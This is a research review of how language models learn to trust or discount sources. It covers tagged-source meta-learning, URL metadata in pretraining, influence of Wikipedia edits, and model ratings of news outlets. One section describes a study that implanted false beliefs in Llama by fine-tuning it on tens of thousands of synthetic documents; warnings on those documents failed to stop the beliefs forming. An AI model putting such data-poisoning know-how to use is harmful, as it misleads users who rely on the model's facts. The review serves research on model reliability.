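*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn more from an invented source that was always right than from one that was always wrong. The researchers took 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering facts such as occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with random aliases, so the model might train on the question "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen". Other lines of training text, called definitions, linked an alias to a name. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string that stood for its source. Because the tags were random, the model could not have learned to favour one over the other in its earlier training.

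In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on definitions and questions together. Definitions tagged reliable always matched the answers, and those tagged unreliable never did. In the second stage, they trained the model on definitions alone, with new people and aliases. These definitions were all correct, so only the tags could make a difference.

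| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| First-stage answers | Fit Cleopatra (xyz was a queen) | Don't fit Socrates (abc lived in the UK) |
| Second-stage definition | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Model's later answers | More often fit Darwin | Less often fit Curie |

After the second stage, the model was more accurate on questions about aliases whose definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but held across 20 runs with different tags and aliases, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage had changed how much the model would learn from later text. The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared in three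 other model families, on questions about films and books, and weakly in a tiny model that the researchers trained from scratch.

They also tried tags that were not always accurate. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people and the unreliable tag was wrong for 95%, the model relied more on the reliable source's wrong definitions than on the unreliable source's correct ones, even though it had also trained on answers that contradicted the wrong definitions. Rating a whole outlet has the same drawback, since a reputable newspaper's mistake can be trusted over a disreputable newspaper's true exclusive.

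In the second stage, the researchers also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never encountered. When they asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this, since a model that had learned to favour the reliable source should have done worse with the new tag. Perhaps the model mostly learned to discount the bad source, which would make the experiment a better analogy for deprecating a newspaper than for endorsing one. That would still only explain equal results for the new and reliable tags. The new tag's advantage disappeared when the researchers combined the two stages into one.

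### How a source can affect learning

The researchers' main explanation concerns gradients. Training reduces a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss is a list showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Let g_D be the gradient for a definition, g_Q the gradient for a question about the same alias with its answer, and η the size of a training step. In the simplest kind of training, one step on the definition changes the parameters by −η g_D, and the loss on the question changes by approximately:

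−η (g_D · g_Q)

The dot product g_D · g_Q multiplies the two gradients number by number and adds up the results. If it is positive, training on the definition also improves the model's answer to the question. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Here is an invented example with only two parameters and a step size of 0.01:

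| | Gradient for definition | Gradient for question | Dot product | Cosine similarity | Change in loss on question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| Unreliable tag | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | 15 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

Both definitions help, but the one with the reliable tag helps more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found this pattern in the real model. They took a model trained only on first-stage text and compared the gradients for new definitions with those for the matching questions. The gradients were more closely aligned when the definition carried the reliable tag. The first stage had therefore prepared the model to learn more from text from the reliable source.

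The researchers can't say what produces the alignment. They considered another explanation, that the model recalls a definition's tag when answering and ignores the definition if the tag is bad. To check, they trained simple classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity while it answered, but the classifiers failed with the usual word order. A source may therefore affect how well a model learns a claim even if the model keeps no usable record of where the claim came from.

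This result should be applied to real newspapers with care, because the experiment treats a source as reliable if its statements agree with the rest of the training text, whether or not they are true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that popular conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way, because many pages support one another. A model could also learn to discount the Daily Mail without any influence from Wikipedia, if the newspaper's stories often conflicted with other text. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that released models favour some named sources over others, but this preference need not come from a reference site's judgment.

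The effect is also likely to be weaker for newspapers than for tags. Text with one tag was always right and text with the other was always wrong, whereas even the invented newspaper with many false exclusives was right about 92% of the time, compared with 99% for a reputable one. Tags made less difference to learning when they revealed less about accuracy.

If the effect occurs in pretraining, Wikipedia may gain the most influence from it. The researchers suggest that a Wikipedia article is likely to be more useful than a post on the forum 4chan for predicting other text. A model might then learn more from reading a Wikipedia article once than from reading an ordinary web page once, so counting readings would understate Wikipedia's influence. Nobody has measured this, and the researchers used only toy datasets.

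### Web addresses in front of documents

A model can treat sources differently only if it can tell them apart. Developers usually discard a page's address when they extract its text, so the model may have only the writing to go by. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with this method, called MeCo, did as well on a set of tests after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion.

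The model learned faster even when it couldn't use site names to identify sources with good reputations. It only needed labels showing which documents came from the same site. When the researchers replaced each domain with its own meaningless string, the average score was again 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without addresses.

This doesn't show that the model ignored reliability. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags were meaningless too, and Pythia still learned to treat them differently. Gao and colleagues suggest that their model may learn to prioritise useful sites, or may simply organise what it learns by site regardless of quality, but their experiments don't show which it does.

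The model did learn some associations with the addresses. When the researchers put the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, in front of test questions, the model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test. It scored 53.6% with 4chan's address and 54.7% with no address. Wikipedia's address made the model less likely to produce abusive text. A model that has learned what kind of writing appears on each site can imitate that writing when given the site's address. The researchers didn't separately test whether the model adopts Wikipedia's claim when 4chan contradicts it.

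*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared web addresses with other labels. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. Models trained with full addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training, but only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With no examples, the average scores were 46.9% and 46.7%, too close to mean much. The researchers also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

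Labels giving a page's educational score brought no improvement in that study, and adding them to the addresses made the results worse. It would be easy to conclude that models can't use ratings of quality. But a follow-up by an overlapping team, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that the scores had been too coarse. FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages with rounded scores of 3, 4 or 5, so the original labels had just three values. When the team used unrounded scores, written as numbers from 25 to 50, the model learned faster:

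| Label in front of each document | Average on nine tests, with worked examples |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Domain only | 47.2% |
| Educational score, three values | 46.6% |
| Educational score, 25 to 50 | 47.3% |

The gaps are only about a point, though the team averaged three runs for each label that helped. Combining an address with a detailed score worked no better in the end than using either alone.

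These experiments are closer to ordinary pretraining than the tag experiment is, because the researchers trained models from scratch on real web pages. But the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and they trained on billions of tokens rather than trillions. The tests measured general knowledge and common sense, and an educational score doesn't measure accuracy, so the results don't show whether a label such as "deprecated" would make a model more careful about a newspaper's claims.

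### Warnings on false documents

Writing a warning on a document is a more direct way to tell a model that the document is unreliable. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested such warnings as part of a larger study of implanting false beliefs in language models. For each false claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, from an imaginary world where the claim was true. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on those documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

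The experiment covered 24 claims that varied in plausibility. Some described possible but false recent events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022. Others sounded technical, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

Without warnings, the model came to believe most of the claims, judging by fairly demanding tests. After training on documents that gave 450°F as the usual temperature for baking cakes, for example, it had to write software for a smart oven and answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries. The researchers also told models that their training had included something false, and had another model argue with them. The beliefs mostly survived, except for some of the blatantly false ones.

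The researchers then put a warning at the top of every document. In the short version, they described the document as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. In the longer version, they also summarised the invented claims and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A more conspicuous label calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" did no better.

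The model could interpret the warnings correctly. When the researchers showed it the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or learned the claims anyway.

Models can also fail to discount bad information in a prompt. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions, each with a predicted answer and the predictor's stated accuracy. Both models shifted towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. This experiment involved no training, so it can't explain Slocum and colleagues' results, but it suggests that stating that a source is unreliable does little to stop models from relying on it, whether in training or in a prompt.

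One kind of instruction did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. The instruction, placed at the start, said that the claims were false but the model must pretend they were true. When the researchers removed it, the model no longer believed the claims. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a role rather than how it answers as itself. A similar instruction on ordinary documents reduced belief but didn't always prevent it.

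Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a document's apparent credibility affected belief. They rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none, and found no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat on certain tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause isn't clear.

The apparent conflict with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding may come from differences in training. They first showed their model, over thousands of examples, that one source was right and the other wrong, whereas Slocum and colleagues relied on the institutions' existing reputations. Slocum and colleagues' model also trained on 40,000 documents that all agreed with one another, and with so much repetition, a source's reputation may have had little further effect. A model that encounters a claim only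 a few times might depend more on who made it, but that remains to be tested.

### When an article reports a claim and rejects it

Encyclopedia articles often repeat a false claim to reject it. An article about Breitbart might describe its "Friends of Hamas" story and call it false. If models learned the claim but not the rejection, such sentences would spread the errors editors were trying to correct.

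The disclaimer tests give some reason to worry, but they are a poor match for an encyclopedia sentence that mentions a false claim. Each test document had a warning at the top, followed by hundreds of words that treated the claim as established fact. To predict those words, the model had to treat the claim as true. An encyclopedia sentence usually rejects the claim and often gives the correct account too, so there is much less text that could teach the model the false claim.

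A small side experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues comes closer. They replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not" and trained a model on those definitions alone. Direct questions about the name behind an alias showed that the model had learned the "is" statements better, but questions about the person's attributes, such as where the person had lived, did not. The model may therefore have kept some of the association between an alias and a name even when the sentence denied it. The researchers mention this only in a footnote, so it is weak evidence.

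The amount of text also matters. Slocum and colleagues found that belief in a claim typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. A 40-token sentence would have to be repeated 25,000 times to reach one million tokens. Fine-tuning and pretraining aren't directly comparable, and a model may learn an uncontested fact from much less text. Still, a rejected claim in a single article is unlikely to produce belief by itself.

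Deleting a false claim altogether may also leave copies elsewhere uncontradicted. In the invented bridge collapse, 200 web pages blamed sabotage. If Wikipedia's article omits the sabotage story, it gives the model no explicit evidence against those pages. If the article instead states that investigators ruled out sabotage and found corrosion, it provides that evidence, though it also mentions sabotage once more. The second version is probably better to train on, but nobody appears to have compared the two.

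### How data attribution works

To measure the effect of a particular edit, a researcher needs to know how a model would have turned out without it. Data attribution is the name for methods that estimate how much a given training document affected a given output. For a document d and a question q, the quantity of interest is:

influence of d on q = (loss on q after training without d) − (loss on q after training with d)

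A positive result means the document made the model better at predicting the answer. Researchers could measure this directly by training the model twice, once with the document and once without it. They use approximations instead because this would require another training run for every document, which is infeasible for a corpus with billions of documents.

TrackStar computes the gradient for each document and for the question, then ranks the documents by how similar their gradients are to the question's. As in the tag experiment, the reasoning is that if two gradients point the same way, a training step on the document should also improve the answer. TrackStar can handle models with billions of parameters and very large corpora. But a high score shows only that training on a document would help the model answer the question, and a researcher can compute a score even for a document that the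 model never trained on.

MAGIC saves the model's state at every training step, then works backwards from the final loss on a question to calculate how each document contributed. This comes much closer to the influence defined above, but it needs more computing resources, so researchers have to use it on smaller training runs. They can check its estimates by removing some groups of documents, retraining, and comparing the predicted effects with the real ones.

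Auditors could in principle use either method to trace a model's opinion of a newspaper back to particular pages. They would still have to work out whether a sourcing decision was responsible for the text on those pages.

### 125 edits about animal welfare

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are volunteers who add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) collected 125 of the group's edits across 115 articles and used attribution to estimate the edits' influence on two Llama models. Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses its authors' ties to animal-welfare research organisations.

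The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as whether a particular supermarket sells cage-free eggs. They wrote another 90 about other aspects of the same companies and people, such as how many stores the supermarket has. If the edits scored highly only because they were longer or better written than other passages, they should score highly on both sets.

For TrackStar, the researchers used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and paired 36 edited sections with 36 other sections from the same articles, such as company histories. For MAGIC, they fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. Because training order can affect the scores, they repeated the fine-tuning with five different orders.

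| Measure | Animal-welfare questions | General questions | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar: edited sections among the five top-ranked | 68.0% | 51.7% | 50% |
| MAGIC: edited passages among the ten most influential, in each run | 10 | 4 to 6 | 5 |

MAGIC's estimates seem sound for this small model. In each run, the researchers removed five groups of documents in turn, and MAGIC correctly predicted the order of the effects every time. They report the probability of a perfect match by chance as below 10⁻²³ per run, which is far too low. Five groups have only 120 possible orders, so the probability is about one in 120. But ten perfect matches in ten runs, counting both sets of questions, are very unlikely to be luck.

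The comparison is hard to interpret because a question about eggs has more in common with a passage about eggs than with one about store locations, whoever wrote them. The general questions rule out writing quality as the explanation, but they can't separate the effect of the volunteers' edits from the effect of any text about animal welfare. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would require a comparison with animal-welfare text by other writers. They also didn't compare articles before and after the edits, which would be the most relevant comparison for studying a change in sourcing.

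They then trained two more copies of the small model, one only on the edited passages and the other only on the random ones. They measured how well each copy predicted text using perplexity, a standard metric for which lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on animal-welfare text | Perplexity on random Wikipedia text |
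|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Trained on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

The model trained on the edits had 32% lower perplexity on animal-welfare text than the one trained on random passages. The paper's abstract describes the test text as "held-out", meaning the models hadn't trained on it. But the methods section describes testing them on the same two sets of passages used for training, and mentions no separate test set. If the researchers did that, some of the improvement comes from memorization. Even on new text, we would expect a model to get better at predicting the kind of passage it had just trained on.

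The paper's subtitle refers to "LLM values", but the researchers measured prediction and acknowledge that they did not measure conversation. A model can become better at predicting a sentence about battery cages without becoming more likely to mention them to a user, criticise a restaurant, or change its advice about food.

The edits that ranked high for influence in most runs gave concrete, dated details, such as a supermarket's commitment to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Brief statements of a politician's position usually ranked low. If this holds more widely, removing a specific claim from an article should affect a model more than removing a vague one, even if each is a single sentence.

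### From 236 documents to trillions of tokens

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have already influenced the leading chatbots. They accept that one document's influence shrinks as the corpus grows, but point out that developers train on Wikipedia several times. They assume a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, an extra weight of three for Wikipedia and three passes over the data, and compare this with their own rough figure of one trillion tokens for the small model's pretraining:

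15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

By this calculation, the edits would have a little over half as much influence on a leading model as on the small one. With some allowance for uncertainty, the estimated reduction is twofold to fivefold.

This calculation uses the wrong baseline. MAGIC measured the edits' influence in a fine-tuning run where they made up half the documents, not within a trillion tokens of pretraining. If each of the 118 passages has 300 tokens, then even a model that trains on each one nine times gets only about 319,000 of its 15 trillion tokens from them, or one in 47 million. Their share of the training text has fallen by a factor of more than 20 million, not two to five.

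The assumption of nine readings is also generous, since Olmo 3's pretraining included less than one full pass over Wikipedia.

However, a smaller share of the corpus doesn't reduce influence in the same proportion. Most of those 15 trillion tokens have nothing to do with a particular supermarket's eggs and do little to change what a model learns about them. The amount of other text on the same subject matters more, so edits to articles on obscure subjects should have the most influence. Brazilek and colleagues expect news reports and press releases to reinforce the edits, which is plausible. But if the same facts are already in the news, the model could have learned them without the edits, so the edits would be a less important cause.

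Training on one article many times may also be a poor substitute for training on many sources about the same subject. When Slocum and colleagues made their documents less varied while keeping the number at 40,000, their model did about as well on direct questions but was much less likely to use the claim in tasks and estimates where it was only indirectly relevant. Extra passes over a Wikipedia article might therefore teach a model to repeat a fact when asked, but not to apply it elsewhere.

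## How finished models rate and prefer sources

Training experiments show that a model can learn to treat sources differently, but most of them use artificial data. Researchers have tested finished models with the names of real news outlets. In some studies they ask a model to rate an outlet. In others they give it a task, such as choosing between two articles, and check whether changing the outlet's name changes the result. Models favour some outlets over others, and their ratings often agree with those of professional raters. But this agreement doesn't show where a model got its judgments, and Wikipedia is only one possible source.

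### Asking models to rate news sites

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked models to rate thousands of news websites. Their 2025 revision covers 7,523 sites and nine models from 2024, made by OpenAI, Google and Meta. Each prompt contained only a web address, such as reuters.com. The model had to give a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it did not know the site. Yang and Menczer compared these scores with the combined expert score that Lin and colleagues had built from several organisations' ratings.

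Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two raters rank the sites. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, it averaged 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and the experts.

The models' correlation of 0.50 with the experts is higher than the correlation between some of the experts' own rating sets. The models agreed more with one another than with the experts, which Yang and Menczer suggest comes from overlapping training data. The models therefore differ from the experts in many of the same ways, which we wouldn't expect if they had simply memorised the experts' scores.

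Larger models declined to rate a site more often than smaller models from the same company. Prama and Islam found the same pattern in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, which tested nine models on 20 popular Bangladeshi outlets. Smaller models were more likely to make something up. Yang and Menczer checked the answers for 200 sites by hand and found that five of the nine models they tested had mistaken aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Refusals would probably matter less in a test of Wikipedia's rulings, because editors mostly rule on sources that many people want to cite.

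Models can also label an outlet's politics. Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *LLMs Left, right, and center*, tested a November 2023 version of GPT-4 on 5,877 sites. They report a correlation of 0.89 between the model's labels and the political labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, but the model declined to label about two-thirds of the sites.

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, collected text from the homepages of 2,302 English-language outlets. They gave this text, not just an address, to six models from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to call each outlet reliable or unreliable. All six gave usable answers for 2,286 outlets, of which the ratings company NewsGuard considered 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

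The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. Some were much less accurate on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick rated 35% of them (roughly 416 outlets) as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini rated 32% as unreliable.

Loru and colleagues then removed the homepage text and gave two of the models only the web address. They scored the results with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77, so most of their performance didn't depend on reading the page. The models had presumably learned something about many of these outlets in training, although an address can also contain clues.

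### Political differences in the ratings

Yang and Menczer tested for political bias using 2,683 sites that they could classify as left- or right-leaning from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them. They subtracted the expert score from each model's rating, so a positive result meant the model rated the site higher than the experts did. In the abstract, they describe all nine models as having a liberal bias, but in the results section they report a statistically significant bias in only seven, all except GPT-4 and o1-mini.

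Subtracting the expert score is meant to correct for experts rating left-leaning sites more highly on average, but it may not do so fully. Suppose experts give a left-leaning site 0.7 and a right-leaning site 0.5, while a model gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The calculation counts this as a liberal bias, but the model may only have exaggerated a difference that the experts also saw.

Loru and colleagues found a similar tilt with a different method. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The researchers suggest that because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text, models confuse legitimate conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use similar words. The keywords the models listed to explain their ratings of unreliable outlets often included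 "trump", "biden" and "deep state". If this explanation is right, a model could rate conservative newspapers too low without learning from a list of approved sources.

The ratings also depend heavily on the prompt. All nine models favoured right-leaning sites when Yang and Menczer told them to identify as Republicans, and eight favoured left-leaning sites when told to identify as Democrats. Telling a model to identify as an Independent brought its ratings closer to the experts' than giving it no political identity. A single rating is therefore weak evidence of how a model would rate the same outlet under other prompts.

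### Experts and voters

A model that agrees with experts may disagree with much of the public. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared experts and the public with three open models: Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) and GPT-OSS 120B (August 2025). For 27 American outlets, it used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting and a YouGov survey that recorded trust by party.

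| Correlation of credibility ratings, American outlets | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The models' ratings were much closer to the experts' than to any group of voters', and closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The experts' ratings were also closer to Democrats'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues argue that the models' apparent left-wing bias may come from following experts, not from a political position of their own. This could explain why models and Democrats agree, but not the tilt that both Yang and Menczer, and Loru and colleagues, found when they compared models with experts directly.

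The table lists a correlation of −0.05 between Llama's ratings and those of Independents. If the same ratings were used throughout, it would have to be about 0.25 or more, because Llama's ratings correlate at 0.81 with the experts' and the experts' correlate at 0.77 with those of Independents. The likely reason is that the researchers asked for ratings on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale in one comparison and on YouGov's in the other, so the two comparisons used different ratings. Some of the gap between experts and voters may therefore come from the wording of the question. With only 27 outlets, small differences between models could also be due to chance.

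On 20 German outlets, the models' correlations with Media Bias/Fact Check were even higher, at 0.86 to 0.93. All these figures are well above Yang and Menczer's average of 0.50. Wenzel Neves and colleagues tested models on a few dozen prominent outlets against one rater, while Yang and Menczer used thousands of sites and the combined ratings of several raters. Models may also have trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, which are free to read online.

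### The same news under different names

Asking a model to rate a source doesn't show whether the model uses that rating. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested source preferences more directly by giving models equivalent content under different source names. The twelve models came from six companies, dated from 2024 and early 2025, and were fairly small. The largest open one had 14.7 billion parameters.

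The researchers wrote 25 pairs of short news stories, each pair covering the same topic in different words. They labelled the two stories with the names of different outlets and asked the model to act as a news editor and choose which one to publish, based on journalistic standards. They tried every pairing of 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, right and centre, and controlled for the order of the stories. The outlets included the Daily Mail, Breitbart, Newsmax and the Daily Caller, all of which Wikipedia's editors have deprecated.

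Each outlet's preference percentage is a simple proportion:

preference percentage = 100 × (comparisons the outlet won) / (comparisons it took part in)

If the names made no difference, every outlet would win about 50% of the time. With GPT-4.1 Mini, the outlets' win rates had a standard deviation of 18 points, so a typical outlet was well above or below 50%. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the outlets similarly.

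A preference can disappear if a model doesn't recognise the label. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle, @apfactcheck. Preferences can also depend on the subject. In a similar test with research papers, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for medical papers and 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Khan and colleagues found that preferences for news outlets depended less on the subject. Models may therefore be poor at reproducing rulings that vary by topic, like Wikipedia's on the Anti-Defamation League, but the study didn't test this.

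### Real articles and an instruction that failed

The next test used real news from AllSides, the company that rates outlets' political leanings. For each of 3,855 events, AllSides had collected one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. Khan and colleagues asked the models to pick the best of the three under several conditions:

- With the outlets' names hidden, the models had only the titles and text.
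- With the names shown, they had the correct outlet for each article.
- With the names swapped, an article from a right-leaning outlet might carry the name of a left-leaning one, and the reverse.

Showing the outlets' names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and swapping the names changed the choices again. Most models favoured articles labelled with left-leaning or centrist outlets. They chose articles from right-leaning outlets more often when those articles carried the favoured names, so the preference was partly for the name, not only for the writing or the political viewpoint. The smaller models from several companies showed little preference.

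In another version, the researchers added the instruction "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources" and told the models to consider only the quality of the article. These instructions barely reduced the preference and sometimes increased it.

Instructions did have an effect in a separate experiment with Amazon sellers, where telling GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price raised how often it chose the cheapest offer from 48.4% to 70%. It may be easier for a model to give more weight to something in the prompt than to ignore an association it has learned.

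Source labels can affect how models rate a text even when they don't name a publication. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, a press release about a 2025 experiment, reports that models agreed less with an unchanged text when researchers attributed it to a person from China. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, agreement by DeepSeek, a Chinese model, fell by up to 75%. No encyclopedia bans sources because their authors are Chinese, so this bias must come from something other than source bans. Biases about newspapers could have similar origins.

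### Government, newspaper or stranger

Real outlets have reputations, which makes it hard to separate how a model treats the Guardian from how it treats newspapers in general. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) therefore used invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users as sources. It tested 13 open models from 2024 and 2025, in four families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

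Each question was about an invented person, place or thing. The model received two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as someone's nationality, and had to choose between the two answers. Because the facts were fictional and both answers were plausible, the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. The researchers recorded the probability of each answer, first without sources and then with them:

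source preference = P(A, when A comes from source x and B from source y) − P(A, with no sources)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives answer A, as a share of the total probability it gives A and B. Subtracting the second term removes any preference for A unrelated to the source. For example, a model might give A a probability of 60% without sources. If this rises to 75% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues averaged the result over 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts and presented each pair in both orders.

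Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The ranking mostly held when the researchers let the models answer that the question couldn't be settled.

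A model can therefore favour a newspaper over a social media user without knowing anything about either. Wikipedia's editors also generally prefer established publications, as do many other people whose writing is in the training data. A test with real names would need to separate this general preference from the effect of a particular newspaper's reputation.

### How repetition reversed the ranking

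Schuster and colleagues then gave the claim from social media more support, while a government agency still backed the other answer. They measured how far the models' average source preference moved:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 points |
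| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

Every model switched to the social media claim when the table appeared twice, even when both copies came from the same user. The models kept favouring the government when the table appeared once with two named supporters. They responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of supporters.

The source preference could be much smaller than the effect of repetition. Gemma 3 4B favoured government over social media by 3.4 points, while repetition moved the result by 33.2. Telling models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better, and when combined with a prompt about credibility, it reduced the effect of repetition in the Gemma model by almost 80%.

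The prompts were short and artificial, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Still, the result suggests that a model may accept a newspaper's claims despite rating the newspaper poorly if several copies of a story appear in the prompt.

### When ratings and behaviour differ

Both behavioural studies also asked the models directly which sources were better. Khan and colleagues had them compare outlets by name alone, then calculated preference percentages as before. The table gives the standard deviation across the 60 outlets, where a larger number means stronger preferences:

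| Model | Asked to compare outlets | Asked to choose an article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral Nemo | 28.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

A model that always followed one strict ranking of all 60 outlets would score between 29 and 30. Mistral Nemo came close when asked about the outlets, but its preferences were about a third as strong when it chose between articles. We should expect some reduction, because an article gives the model something to judge besides the outlet's name. The order of the outlets could also change. How closely a model's stated ranking matched the one implied by its choices varied widely between models and types of source.

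Schuster and colleagues compared stated and behavioural preferences in 195 cases (15 contrasts between sources for each of 13 models). In 139 cases, both preferences were in the same direction, but the stated one was significantly stronger. In 38, about a fifth, the model significantly preferred one source when asked and the other when it had to resolve a conflict. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, rated older people as more credible but favoured information from younger people.

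A developer who only asks a model about the Daily Mail could therefore overestimate how much the newspaper's reputation affects the model's work, or even get the direction of the effect wrong. A model might repeat Wikipedia's rating in conversation but ignore it when summarising the news, or the reverse.

### Why agreement does not prove inheritance

Suppose a study found that a model's ratings matched Wikipedia's for 82% of outlets. This might look like strong evidence that the model had learned them from Wikipedia. But imagine that the editors and the model each sort 100 outlets into reliable and unreliable, that each gets 90 right, and that their mistakes are independent:

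| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia right | 81 outlets | 9 outlets |
| Wikipedia wrong | 9 outlets | 1 outlet |

Wikipedia and the model agree on 82 outlets, the 81 that both got right and the one that both got wrong, even if the model never trained on Wikipedia. The ten outlets that Wikipedia got wrong are better evidence of copying, because an independent model would share only one of those mistakes, while a model that had copied the list would share all ten. Shared mistakes still wouldn't prove copying, because Wikipedia's editors could have relied on the same misleading news reports that the model trained on.

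At least five explanations could account for a match, and more than one may be true of the same model.

The model may have learned from Wikipedia's articles about outlets or from copies of its perennial sources list elsewhere on the web. None of these studies isolated this effect.

**Other raters.** Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched models' explanations of their ratings for mentions of raters. AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check appeared in 1.8% of GPT-OSS's explanations, 0.04% of Llama's and none of Mixtral's. The researchers conclude that two of the three models were trained on expert ratings. That is plausible, but a rater's name can appear in training data without its ratings. Ratings can also influence a model's output without their source appearing in the explanation. The researchers report no mentions of Wikipedia, but their search started from the raters in their own dataset.

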